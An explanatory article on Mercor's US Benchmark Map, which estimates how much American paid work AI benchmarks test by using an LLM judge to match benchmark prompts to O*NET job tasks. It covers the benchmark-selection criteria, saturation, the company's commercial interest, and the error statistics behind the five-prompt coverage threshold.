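# Mercor's US Benchmark Map: how much American work AI benchmarks test

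## What Mercor published, and how benchmarks and jobs are described

The US Benchmark Map is an interactive web page that shows how much of Americans' paid work AI benchmarks test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing these models, released the map in October 2026. Mercor used a language model to match items from 29 benchmarks to the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and job tasks, and counted a job task as covered if it had at least five matching items.

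Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, the page that carries the map, reports that the index contains 29 benchmarks. Of 923 occupations, 208 (about 23%) have at least one covered job task, and of 18,797 job tasks, 924 (about 5%) are covered. The page also estimates that about 90% of American working hours go to job tasks with little or no coverage. This figure is an estimate rather than a count because it also depends on how workers divide their hours among their job tasks, for which Mercor used figures produced by a language model.

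The 23% and 5% figures differ because of how "covered" is defined. An occupation with twenty job tasks counts as covered even if nineteen of them have no test items.

Developers routinely publish benchmark scores with a new model, and people may take a high score as a sign that the model can do somebody's job. Job tasks that no benchmark covers have no scores. Mercor concludes that nobody can easily tell how well AI models would handle most paid work in the US. It calls its results provisional and intends to update them as it adds benchmarks.

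Mercor, founded in 2023, pays people with professional experience, such as bankers, lawyers and management consultants, to produce the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. Its co-founder Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network had more than five million experts and that the company was valued at $20 billion. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that most of the work so far has gone to frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Mercor also sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in work that AI models have not yet been tested on.

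### Benchmarks, prompts and agents

Each item in a benchmark is a prompt, named after the message the model receives. Benchmark designers often call it a task, which can be confused with the tasks that make up a job. A prompt is a single assignment based on particular facts or files, while a job task is a general description of something that people in an occupation do repeatedly.

In the simplest benchmarks, each prompt is an exam question, a form that office work rarely takes. AIME 2025, for instance, consists of 30 competition mathematics problems. Every answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, so scoring only requires checking whether the model gave the right one.

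APEX-Agents is a closer approximation. It belongs to the AI Productivity Index (APEX), Mercor's own family of benchmarks for professional work, which the map includes. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 prompts, split evenly among the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one of the shorter prompts, the AI model must report the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer health company Kenvue (KVUE) to two decimal places. The ratio is a company's share price divided by its profit per share. The share price must come from the discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that values a company by the cash it should generate in future, and the profit per share from a set of annual financials dated December 23, 2025. The prompt doesn't include the location of either file.

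The arithmetic is a single division, and most of the work is finding the right numbers. The benchmark is agentic because the model must use tools or files to carry out the assignment, while other benchmarks only require it to answer a question. Each prompt in APEX-Agents belongs to a "world", a simulated project with an average of 166 files and nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets. To build a world, professionals took roles such as partner, analyst and customer and worked through a made-up client project for five to ten days. The model gets access to what they left behind and can open files, search PDFs and run calculations, up to a limit of 250 steps, but it cannot search the web. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists APEX-1, an older member of the family, as single-turn. In APEX-1, the model receives a question, with any reference files, and returns one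 answer.

These assignments are fairly substantial. Experts who had not written the prompts did 96 of them from scratch and took 1.37 hours each on average, less than the 1.70 hours estimated for the same prompts.

A model's APEX-Agents score depends on the scoring rule as well as the prompts. For each prompt, experts wrote between one and ten criteria, short statements that are either true or false of the model's output. A second language model, which agreed with human graders on 98.5% of 747 trial gradings, checks the criteria one at a time. The model under test passes only if it meets every criterion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight models that Vidgen and colleagues tested, passed 24.0% of the time. Under a softer rule that gives credit for each criterion met, the same outputs earned 39.5%. Vidgen and colleagues prefer the strict rule for their leaderboard because they regard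 all the criteria as must-haves.

Scores have since risen steeply. Mercor's public scoreboard, *APEX Benchmarks*, showed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% in late November 2026. This figure and the earlier one may come from different versions of the benchmark, so the size of the rise is approximate.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close together near the maximum that it no longer separates the leading models. There is no agreed threshold for saturation. AIME 2025 is an extreme case, with five models at 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models must edit code to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, the top five models score between 93.5% and 98.2%. ProgramBench, where models must rebuild whole programs from scratch, is far from saturated. The best model scores 20.0% and the fifth best scores 6.3%.

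Models that have saturated one set of prompts can still score lower on new prompts for the same kind of work. Mercor extended SWE-bench Verified with 50 prompts of its own, and Claude Opus 5 scored 82.0% on the extension, compared with 93.5% on the original. For the map, Mercor chose benchmarks that were not yet saturated. It acknowledges that some job tasks may therefore lack coverage because models already do well on the older tests for them.

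### How O*NET describes work

The other half of the map describes jobs using O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the Department of Labor's database of occupations and what workers in each one do. The map uses three levels of the database, each nested in the one above.

| Level | Number on the map | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job family | 22 | Legal |
| Occupation | 923 | Lawyers |
| Job task | 18,797 | Supervise legal assistants |

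Job families differ in size; Legal has 7 occupations and Healthcare Practitioners has 89. The digits before the hyphen in each occupation's code identify its family. Lawyers have the code 23-1011, while management consultants (13-1111) and financial analysts (13-2051) both belong to the business and financial family.

An occupation has about 20 job tasks on average. Lawyers have 22, of which Mercor reproduces six:

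- drafting and reviewing legal documents
- advising clients on transactions, liability and whether to sue
- interpreting laws and rulings for individuals and businesses
- analyzing the probable outcomes of cases in the light of precedent
- presenting evidence in civil and criminal litigation
- supervising legal assistants

The six statements vary widely in scope. The one about documents covers wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts, any of which could occupy a specialist for a whole career, while the one about legal assistants is three words long. Some are also easier to turn into benchmark prompts than others. A designer can give a model a folder of documents and ask for a lease, but a courtroom or a struggling trainee is harder to reproduce in a prompt. Because the statements don't specify hours, a simple count of job tasks gives supervising assistants the same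 weight as drafting every kind of legal document.

The list is also incomplete, although O*NET aims at completeness. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* reports on an October 2026 working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The researchers turned workers' accounts of their days into task lists for six occupations. Their lists matched 75% of the job tasks in O*NET and added 79 that O*NET lacks. That is about 13 per occupation, which is large compared with an average list of 20. The number of missing tasks must depend partly on how finely one divides a job. Still, 18,797 is best read as the size of a standard inventory that omits some of what Americans do at work.

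### Why economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks

Economists were breaking jobs into tasks well before language models existed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated each job as a bundle of tasks to explain why the spread of computers had coincided with rising demand for educated workers. In their account, a computer could take over a task if a programmer could write down the rules for it, as with record-keeping or calculation. It could not take over tasks whose rules nobody knew how to write, such as medical diagnosis and legal writing, but it could make the people who did them more productive. Because most jobs contain both kinds of task, computers changed what people did within an occupation as well as how many people worked in it.

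The line between the two sorts of task has moved since 2003. The law prompts in APEX-Agents include reviewing contracts and drafting motions, which Autor, Levy and Murnane would have said a computer could not do. Their method of breaking jobs into tasks is still useful. If a technology can do only some of the tasks in a job, asking whether it can do "the job" is usually too coarse.

A survey by Vidgen and colleagues illustrates how mixed such a bundle can be. They asked 92 lawyers from Mercor's network, an elite group hardly typical of the profession, how they spend their time. Core activities such as research and drafting took up half of it. The other half went to communication (12.8%), learning (11.4%), administration (11.1%), meetings (10.2%) and time the lawyers called non-productive (4.5%). Contracts and other legal documents accounted for 14.7% of the core half, or roughly 7% of all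 working time, so a model that drafted contracts flawlessly would be valuable but would still not do most of a lawyer's work.

Breaking jobs into tasks also makes it feasible to match them to benchmarks. Deciding whether a prompt involves drafting a legal document is much easier than deciding whether a benchmark tests "being a lawyer". Mercor lets one prompt count toward several job tasks, which is reasonable because a real assignment often involves more than one.

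### What a visitor to the map sees

The map has one tile for each of the 923 occupations, grouped into the 22 job families. Clicking a family opens it. A tile's shade depends on the share of the occupation's job tasks that the benchmarks cover, and occupations with no covered job tasks have a separate shade. A table lists the number of covered occupations in each family, such as 5 of 7 in Legal.

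Visitors to the map can choose whether a job task needs one matching prompt or five to count as covered. The headline figures use five. Switching to one can only increase the coverage shown. Requiring five gives some protection against stray or mistaken matches, but it leaves out job tasks with one to four prompts. This is why the 90% figure refers to "little or no" coverage.

The other switch narrows the full index of 29 benchmarks to the APEX benchmarks alone, so this view can never show more coverage than the full one. Visitors can use it to see how much Mercor's own tests cover and how much of the coverage depends on benchmarks that other organisations built.

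A tile's shade shows how much of an occupation's job tasks benchmarks cover. The shade is the same whether models pass all of the prompts or fail all of them. It also doesn't depend on how many people work in the occupation, so readers can't work out the 90% figure, which concerns hours, from the tiles.

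## Which benchmarks the map counts

The map's coverage figures depend heavily on which benchmarks Mercor put on its list. Adding a benchmark can raise the number of covered job tasks but can't lower it, because new prompts don't cancel old matches. Any rule that excludes benchmarks can therefore reduce measured coverage. Part of this reduction is deliberate, since Mercor wants to know how much work people can test with public, agentic benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, and an old multiple-choice exam doesn't fit that description. If the list lacks a benchmark that does fit, the map can understate coverage.

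Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks for quality and economic relevance. It says it "prioritized" five criteria, which suggests strong preferences rather than strict requirements. The full list is in a separate tab on the map's website, but Mercor's summary of the method names only its own APEX benchmarks as included. GDPval and Harvey LAB, two prominent benchmarks from other organisations, are good test cases for the criteria whether or not they are on the list.

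GDPval, which OpenAI released in October 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the economy. Each prompt requires a finished piece of professional work, and a language model grades the result. Mercor runs 213 of the 220 public prompts, leaving out those that would require its grader to assess videos or archive files. Harvey LAB (Legal Agent Benchmark) is from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Attorneys built its 1,749 prompts across 24 practice areas, and models must produce documents such as memos, court filings and redlines (contracts with proposed changes marked).

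The table gives the best scores on Mercor's scoreboard in late November 2026. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because some are the share of prompts a model passed outright and others are averages that include partial credit.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Prompts Mercor runs | Format | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-1 | Banking, consulting, law, primary care | 400 | Single-turn | 81.1% |
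| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, law | 240 | Agentic | 84.2% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 200 | Agentic | 67.6% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 100 | Single-turn | 71.5% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 213 | Agentic | 88.3% |
| Harvey LAB | Law | 1,749 | Agentic | 27.4% |

### Public prompts, and the exception for APEX

The map counts only benchmarks with at least 25 publicly available prompts. Mercor has to read the prompts to match them to job tasks, and because they are public, anyone who doubts a match can look it up.

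The minimum is low. GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of genomics data analysis, would fail because only 10 of its problems are public, but most benchmarks on Mercor's scoreboard are far larger. Excluding very small benchmarks also costs little coverage. If each prompt matched a single job task, 10 prompts could cover at most two job tasks at the five-prompt threshold, and 25 could cover at most five. (The real limits are higher, since one prompt can match several job tasks.)

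The map also omits private benchmarks, which is a bigger loss. Mercor itself builds evaluations for companies from their own workflows, as Foody explains. Some work that looks untested has probably been tested privately, so the map is a better guide to what the public can know about AI models than to what their developers and largest customers know.

Mercor makes an exception for its own APEX benchmarks, including them even when it keeps the prompts private, because it can read the prompts and do the matching itself. This is the only exception to the rules that raises coverage. It matters most for APEX-1, whose 400 prompts Mercor keeps private, so outsiders cannot check those matches.

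APEX-Agents may not need the exception. Vidgen and colleagues released its prompts and worlds under an open licence, and Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm behind *Intelligence Benchmarking*, runs its own version. However, Mercor's statements about how much of it is open conflict. In *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor describes all 480 prompts as open, but further down the same page it says the full set stays private so that nobody can train models on it. Its methodology page gives the number of prompts as 240. Even a small open portion could meet the minimum of 25.

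Other organisations get no such exception. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) grouped the Remote Labor Index with GDPval and APEX-Agents as a test of real digital work outside coding. However realistic the index's assignments are, they could count only if at least 25 of them were public, whereas an APEX benchmark could qualify with none.

### Agentic work

The second criterion is that the benchmark must be agentic, meaning that the model has to do the work rather than advise on how to do it. A model that can explain how to reconcile a set of accounts may still do it badly. This excludes many of the largest tests, such as MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Matching those questions to job tasks could make large parts of the economy look well tested even if no one had tested a model on the work itself.

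The rule also excludes some realistic work, because in certain occupations the product is a good answer. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with patient care, documentation or medical research. The model writes the next reply, which is scored against criteria written by physicians. It has no files to edit or software to operate, so the benchmark fails the rule as written, even though answering clinical questions is a normal part of a doctor's or pharmacist's day. Applied strictly, the rule lowers measured coverage most in healthcare and other advisory work.

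Whether a benchmark is agentic depends partly on who runs it. NVIDIA scored some prompts in CVDP, its chip design benchmark, in one shot without tools, while Mercor runs the same prompts with tools and several steps. GDPval and Harvey LAB are easier to classify because Mercor runs both as multi-step work and both require finished documents.

Two of Mercor's own benchmarks fit the second criterion poorly. Mercor's methodology classifies APEX-Accounting as single-turn, but its scoreboard describes a test of agents that use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. (*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares models with junior accountants on simplified prompts from this benchmark.) APEX-1 fits less well, since Mercor calls it single-turn in both the methodology and the scoreboard. Mercor's stated exception for APEX covers hidden prompts, not format, so if the list includes APEX-1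 with the rest of the family, it does so despite the second criterion.

### Realistic work, spread across the economy

Under the third criterion, prompts should resemble what businesses often ask people or agents to do, and economically valuable work takes priority over academic difficulty. GDPval, Harvey LAB and the APEX benchmarks clearly meet this criterion, while Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of more than two thousand expert-level academic questions, clearly fails it. BrowseComp, which asks models to search the web for obscure and tangled facts, is a borderline case because journalists and analysts do look for obscure facts, but seldom for ones that somebody has deliberately made hard to find.

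This criterion has no numerical cutoff for such cases, so it leaves Mercor the most room for judgement. It probably lowers coverage for scientists and university teachers, whose work is closest to the academic tests. The emphasis on frequent requests in businesses may also lower coverage of work that is rare but important, or done outside companies.

The fourth criterion caps the number of benchmarks in each job family. Mercor introduced the cap largely because software engineering and research dominate popular benchmarks. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study of 43 agent benchmarks that found a similar tilt toward software. The list on Mercor's methodology page also tilts toward software, with 10 of its 31 benchmarks under coding and software engineering and one under accounting.

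The case for the cap depends on the list being short. If the alternative were to count every benchmark, a cap would only hide coverage. But with 29 places to fill, Mercor will probably reach more new job tasks with a first benchmark for tax or customer service than with an eleventh for coding. Mercor accepts that the cap understates coverage of software engineering but believes it makes the estimate for the whole economy more accurate. That seems plausible, since another coding benchmark would mostly add prompts to job tasks that already have five.

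However, the cap applies to benchmarks rather than prompts, and benchmarks differ widely in how they spread their prompts. Harvey LAB has about 73 prompts for each legal practice area, which could push many of a lawyer's job tasks past the threshold but would add little outside the legal family. GDPval averages five prompts for each of its 44 occupations. On its own, it could cover a job task only if almost all the prompts for an occupation matched that task, or if prompts written for other occupations also matched it. So although GDPval is among the broadest benchmarks of professional work, it would add much more to a map that required one prompt per job task than to one that required five. A large number of prompts can also make a benchmark look more varied than it is. RedlineBench, a test of contract editing, takes its 140 prompts from only three negotiations.

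Some benchmark designers reject economic breadth as a goal. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark on O*NET or on each sector's share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of sectors that can use the best models profitably. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12%. This design is sensible for tracking the most capable models, but an insurer would learn very little from it about how well AI handles claims.

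### Saturation, and the cases of GDPval and APEX-Agents

Finally, frontier models must not have saturated the benchmark. Mercor's summary attaches no score to this criterion, which makes high-scoring benchmarks difficult to classify.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) offers a more precise test of saturation. It compares the best score with a ceiling estimated from the evidence, which may be below 100% if, for instance, some of the reference answers are wrong. If the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not yet close to that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated.

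The top five models on Harvey LAB score between 22.4% and 27.4%, with margins of error of about five points, so the benchmark barely separates them. It still clearly meets Mercor's criterion because those models fail most of the prompts.

It is much less clear whether GDPval is saturated. The top five models score between 86.6% and 88.3%, which looks like saturation unless the ceiling is well above 90%. But on 132 new prompts that Mercor wrote in the same style, scores are lower and more spread out. Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 88.3% on the original prompts to 75.8% on the new ones, where the fifth-best model scores 68.7%. The original prompts may be nearly saturated while models still have room to improve at the kind of work they represent.

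The drop does not prove this, because the new prompts could simply be harder. Mercor's extensions vary in difficulty. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on the original Humanity's Last Exam and 70.7% on the extension. A strict reading of the fifth criterion would probably rule out GDPval in its original form. That would be a large loss, because many of its 44 occupations have few other benchmarks.

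APEX-Agents was also nearing saturation by late November, when the top five models scored within seven points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. Scores had more room to rise when Mercor was preparing the map. In early September, Mercor reported best scores of 67.9% on the law prompts, 67.3% on consulting and 55.7% on investment banking.

Mercor also now ranks models on APEX-Agents by the softer rule, which gives partial credit, rather than the strict one that Vidgen and colleagues preferred. The top score of 84.2% probably follows the softer rule. If so, the rise since early 2026 is smaller than a comparison with the first strict scores would suggest. A model can meet 84% of criteria on average and still get something essential wrong in many of its assignments, so APEX-Agents leaves more room for improvement under the strict rule.

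SWE-bench Verified has almost no room left for models to improve. Mercor acknowledges that excluding saturated benchmarks like this one can leave a job task uncovered because models do it well, but also warns that counting them could overstate coverage. This could happen if developers had tuned their models to a particular set of prompts, because high scores would then indicate little about the wider job task.

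If Mercor applies the criterion to future versions of the map by removing benchmarks that models have mastered, coverage could fall because AI has improved, even if nobody has withdrawn a test.

### Benchmarks missing from the list

Mercor's main caveat is that the 29 benchmarks are neither a complete nor a perfectly representative sample of those that would meet its criteria. As Mercor points out, any incomplete list biases the coverage estimate downward, and it is hard to put a limit on how much.

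The size of the error depends on what the missing benchmarks test. Another fifty could leave the count almost unchanged if they all dealt with contracts and code, while five on unusual subjects could raise it noticeably. The five-prompt threshold makes the count more sensitive, because a job task with four matching prompts needs only one more to count as covered. Mercor could get a rough idea of the error by adding its 29 benchmarks in random order, many times over, and plotting the number of covered job tasks. If the curve were still climbing steeply at the end, a longer list would probably cover many more tasks. If it had flattened, the headline figures would be less likely to change much, at least from adding benchmarks similar to those already on the list.

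New benchmarks also appear quickly. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work with 50 environments and 1,789 files, came out on October 27. In one case, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly found that she could claim a valuable exemption on either date, but it failed to warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. DAYJOB looks like a strong candidate for the next version of the map because the work is realistic and agentic, and Surge AI has put a dataset for it online.

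### Mercor's interest in the result

Mercor makes money by selling evaluations and training data, so an occupation that its map shows without benchmarks is a possible market for both. The two products overlap, and Foody told TIME that evaluation and training ultimately use "the same data type". Mercor reports in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that it pays its experts over $4 million a day.

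On November 10, 2026, weeks after the map came out, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million, partly to expand its work on evaluations. He wrote in the announcement that the US has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models. A low coverage figure supports that pitch, and most of Mercor's choices about the benchmark list lower the figure.

Mercor's interests conflict over the APEX exception, because including APEX makes the gap look slightly smaller but also puts Mercor's own products on a map of the whole economy. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* also offers more than 50,000 expert-written assignments for AI developers to license, and one of the datasets carries the APEX Agents name. Models trained on material in the style of a benchmark may improve faster on that benchmark than on the work it represents.

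Mercor has made its conflict of interest easier to manage. It publishes its criteria and its list, so critics can name a benchmark it should have included. It also labels the results provisional and volunteers the main reasons its coverage figures may be too low, which a company determined to exaggerate the gap would be unlikely to do.

The APEX-only view shows what Mercor's benchmarks cover by themselves, which is of limited help to a sceptic who wants to see what the others cover without them. Subtracting the APEX-only view from the full map doesn't show this, because a job task may reach five prompts only by combining three from APEX with two from elsewhere. A switch that removed APEX would solve the problem. An outside group could also repeat the exercise with its own choice of public benchmarks, although it would still have to rely on Mercor's account of the hidden APEX prompts.

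## How test items are matched to job tasks

After choosing its benchmarks, Mercor had to work out which job tasks each prompt tests. People could not realistically check every combination. With 5,000 prompts, a round number used here only for illustration, there would be about 94 million pairs of a prompt and a job task. Mercor therefore used an LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades text. The procedure has three steps:

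1. The judge reads a prompt and tags it with every job task that it considers a match.
2. Mercor counts, for each job task, the prompts from all 29 benchmarks that carry its tag.
3. If the count is five or more, the job task is covered.

Every tag has the same weight, so a prompt that would take an expert ten minutes adds as much to the count as one that would take a day.

### A legal prompt as an example

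Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a page about the legal benchmark of that name, describes a prompt that shows how a test item might be tagged. A law firm partner sends the AI agent a short request about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The agent has access to a data room, the collection of company documents a buyer inspects before a deal. The data room holds eight important contracts and other files that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent must find the change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company gets a new owner. It must then assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

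The table compares this prompt with the six job tasks Mercor quotes for lawyers. The answers are one plausible reading, not the judge's actual tags.

| Lawyers' job task | Match? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting and reviewing legal documents | Yes | The agent reviews contracts and writes a legal memo |
| Advising clients on transactions, liability and whether to sue | Yes | The memo recommends what to do about an acquisition |
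| Interpreting laws, rulings and regulations | Unclear | Contract clauses are not laws, but the compensation plan may raise questions of tax law |
| Analyzing the probable outcomes of cases | No | Nobody has brought a case |
| Presenting evidence in litigation | No | The work doesn't involve a court |
| Supervising legal assistants | No | The agent has no assistants |

On this reading, the prompt counts once toward each of the first two job tasks, and four more prompts like it would cover both. Five such prompts would also cover the third job task if the judge is lenient, but a strict judge would leave it uncovered even after fifty.

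The judge's strictness also matters for the first job task, because O*NET's statement lists six kinds of document and this prompt involves only contracts. A judge that required all six would almost never find a match, so any workable judge has to accept partial matches. As a result, five prompts about merger contracts can cover a job task that also includes writing wills.

The judge can also tag job tasks from other occupations, which often overlap. For example, O*NET's list for legal secretaries includes preparing and processing legal papers such as motions and subpoenas. If a prompt asks for a motion, the judge could reasonably tag the lawyers' job task alone or the secretaries' as well. Mercor reports that its benchmarks barely cover the job tasks of legal secretaries. This low coverage may partly reflect how the judge handles the overlap, because a judge that tagged overlapping tasks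 more often could raise the secretaries' coverage without any new prompts.

The result may also depend on how much text the judge receives. The partner's request is short, but the prompt's 57 grading criteria cover nine legal issues spread across the documents. Including the criteria would give the judge much more information about the work than the request alone.

### The procedure that Mercor adapted

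Mercor based its tagging on a method that Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*. They developed it to compare 43 agentic benchmarks, which contain 72,342 test items in total, to the work Americans do.

Wang and colleagues first built two taxonomies from O*NET, each a tree of categories that narrow at every level. One covers domains of work and has 23 job families, one more than Mercor's map, with 743 occupations and 5,806 job tasks that involve using a computer below them. The other covers skills that many occupations share, such as getting information or working with computers, and has four broad categories at the top and 41 narrow ones at the bottom.

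They then flattened each tree into a list of paths from top to bottom, for instance from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. For each test item, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the item's instructions and the taxonomy, and asked it to identify every relevant path.

Each item could have several labels, and about 77% of items matched more than one work domain, although only 8.5% matched more than three. The number of skills per item varied more widely, with 27% of items needing one skill and about a third needing four or more.

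GPT-5 returned no path in the domain taxonomy for 8.0% of items and none in the skill taxonomy for 3.7%. In each taxonomy, another 0.8% received an invalid path. A missing path is not necessarily a mistake, since some benchmark items don't resemble any paid work. If every item required a path, GPT-5 would have to put these in the nearest category, which would inflate coverage.

Mercor requires five matching prompts for each job task, whereas Wang and colleagues counted a category as covered once a single item matched it. To save money, they tagged items in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage, so they tagged only 10,288 of the 72,342 items. Mercor has to count the matches for each task, so it has the judge tag every prompt.

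### What the human check can show

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5's labels on 90 randomly sampled items. Two annotators sorted each set of labels into one of four groups: fully correct, fully wrong, correct but incomplete, or partly correct with unnecessary labels. The annotators and the model agreed 90.9% of the time on work domains and 89.3% on skills.

An appendix to the paper describes the check differently. In that account, three graduate students reviewed 20 items from each benchmark, and the model's labels matched their judgement for 92% of domains and 93% of skills. The two descriptions may refer to separate rounds of checking. Agreement is around 90% in both, which is reassuring because a sample of 90 has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

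The check gives good reason to trust the model with broad categories, which is mostly what Wang and colleagues needed. Nearly all their coverage figures for work domains are multiples of one twenty-third, the share of a single job family. GDPval's 47.8%, for example, is 11 families out of 23. Many errors don't change coverage at this level. If GPT-5 mistakes a lawyer's work for a paralegal's, the item still counts toward the legal family.

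On Mercor's map, the same mistake would add a prompt to the wrong job task and possibly take one away from the right one. Agreement of 90% on job families is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge picks the right statements from a list of 18,797. Much of what Mercor added describes physical work, such as roofing, which a judge should easily rule out when the prompt is about a spreadsheet. The difficult choices are between nearly identical statements from different occupations, and there are many more of these among job tasks than among job families.

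Missing tags are also harder to detect on a long list. According to the appendix, annotators judged labels the model had already chosen. A person can spot a wrong label by reading it, but has to think of a missing one independently. That is feasible with 23 families or 41 skills, but nobody can keep 18,797 statements in mind, so a similar check of Mercor's tags would probably catch false matches more reliably than missed ones.

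Sometimes the right tag doesn't exist. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found 79 job tasks missing from O*NET by interviewing 132 workers. If a prompt tests one of these tasks, the judge has to either leave it untagged, which hides a real test, or assign it to a similar task, which credits the test to the wrong work.

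A project on workplace accidents shows how much the standard for a match can matter. JAAT is a set of open tools for turning job postings and other text into information about work. JAAT's *Extensions of occupational relatedness* describes using one of these tools to search 111,109 official accident reports for O*NET job tasks. The tool retrieved 6,187 tasks, and the researchers set aside 127 that concerned emergency response. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the remaining 6,060. To pass, a task needed at least one report that supported its essential action, object and defining qualifications, and that showed the work was involved in the accident. Of the tasks reviewed, 610, or about 10%, passed.

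The first of these steps is not comparable to Mercor's judge, because JAAT's tool was meant to produce candidates for review. Some of the 90% also failed because the work was unrelated to the accident, even if the tool had identified it correctly. Still, many text-to-task matches that software accepts may be rejected on a closer reading, and a stricter definition of a match could change Mercor's count considerably.

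### Mercor's expert review

Mercor checked the judge's tags against tags from human experts. This check is more relevant to the map than the one by Wang and colleagues because it concerns individual job tasks, but it covers only prompts from the APEX benchmarks.

APEX prompts are probably easier to tag than most, because Mercor designs them around particular jobs. A prompt written for a law associate gives the judge a strong hint about where to look in O*NET. Other organisations' prompts often lack such hints, and Wang and colleagues found that vague instructions caused most of the disagreements in their own check. One of their examples is a request to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media work because of its subject or as computing work because it involves programming.

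Good agreement on APEX would support the tags for banking, consulting, law, accounting, primary care and software. It would be weaker evidence for the tags on prompts that Mercor didn't write, especially in fields such as teaching or sales. The exception for hidden prompts also applies only to APEX, so the prompts that outsiders can't read are among those that experts have checked.

A single agreement rate would also be hard to interpret. The judge could agree with experts on more than 99.9% of all pairs by tagging nothing, because almost every pair of a prompt and a job task is a mismatch. It would be more useful to report the share of the judge's tags that experts accept and the share of the experts' tags that the judge finds. Coverage can look too high if the judge adds false tags, or too low if it misses correct ones.

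### Why the map requires five prompts

The threshold of five protects the map against occasional false tags, which add up even if the judge is rarely wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmarks contain 5,000 prompts and the judge wrongly tags one in every 10,000 pairs of a prompt and a job task that don't match. Each prompt is paired with all 18,797 job tasks, so the judge would attach almost two false tags to the average prompt, or about 9,400 in total.

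Each job task would receive 0.5 false tags on average (5,000 divided by 10,000). If the errors are independent, the number of false tags per job task follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events. The chance of no false tags is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. The chance of five or more is about 0.017%. Multiplying by 18,797 gives the number of job tasks that would look covered even if no prompt matched them.

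| Prompts required | Job tasks wrongly covered (invented example) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 7,400 |
| 2 | about 1,700 |
| 3 | about 270 |
| 4 | about 33 |
| 5 | about 3 |

Stray tags alone would cover almost two-fifths of all job tasks under a one-prompt rule, overwhelming the real matches, but would barely change a total of 924 under a five-prompt rule. Switching the map from five prompts to one should therefore add both job tasks that benchmarks test lightly and job tasks that the judge tagged by mistake.

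This protection weakens quickly as false tags accumulate. If the average rose from 0.5 to 1 per job task, the five-prompt rule would wrongly count about 69 job tasks as covered instead of 3. At an average of 2, it would wrongly count about 990, more than the total the map now shows as covered. The average depends on the number of prompts as well as the judge's accuracy, and Mercor plans to add benchmarks. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the expected number of false tags for every job task, so a threshold that is safe for 29 benchmarks may be too low for 100.

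A higher threshold also has a cost, because the judge can overlook real matches. Suppose it finds each true match 90% of the time, another invented figure. If exactly five prompts test a job task, the judge has to find all of them, and the chance of that is only 59%. With eight such prompts, the chance of finding at least five is above 99%. The rule is therefore dependable for job tasks that benchmarks test heavily and unreliable for those near the threshold. This affects broad benchmarks most, since they spread their prompts thinly. (Even when all five tags are right, five prompts reveal little about how well a model does the job task.)

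### Errors that repeat

The calculation for false tags assumes that the judge's errors are independent across pairs, which is unlikely. A judge that misreads one prompt will probably misread similar ones, and benchmarks contain many similar prompts.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for both points. The disagreements in their check occurred mainly in two of the 43 benchmarks, ColBench and GAIA, whereas independent errors would have been spread more evenly. To measure how soon new items stopped adding categories, they reshuffled the items they had sampled from each benchmark and repeated their stopping rule 500 times. The process stopped after an average of about eight items on TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning, and about 14 on WebShop, a test of online shopping. The judge mostly placed the remaining items in these benchmarks in categories it had already used.

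The earlier example changes greatly if the errors come in groups. Suppose the 5,000 prompts consist of 250 sets of 20 near-identical prompts, and the judge makes the same decision about every prompt in a set. If it still gets one in 10,000 of these decisions wrong, the average job task still receives 0.5 false tags, but they come in groups of 20. About 460 job tasks would then be wrongly counted as covered under either the one-prompt or the five-prompt rule, a number equal to about half of the map's 924 covered job tasks.

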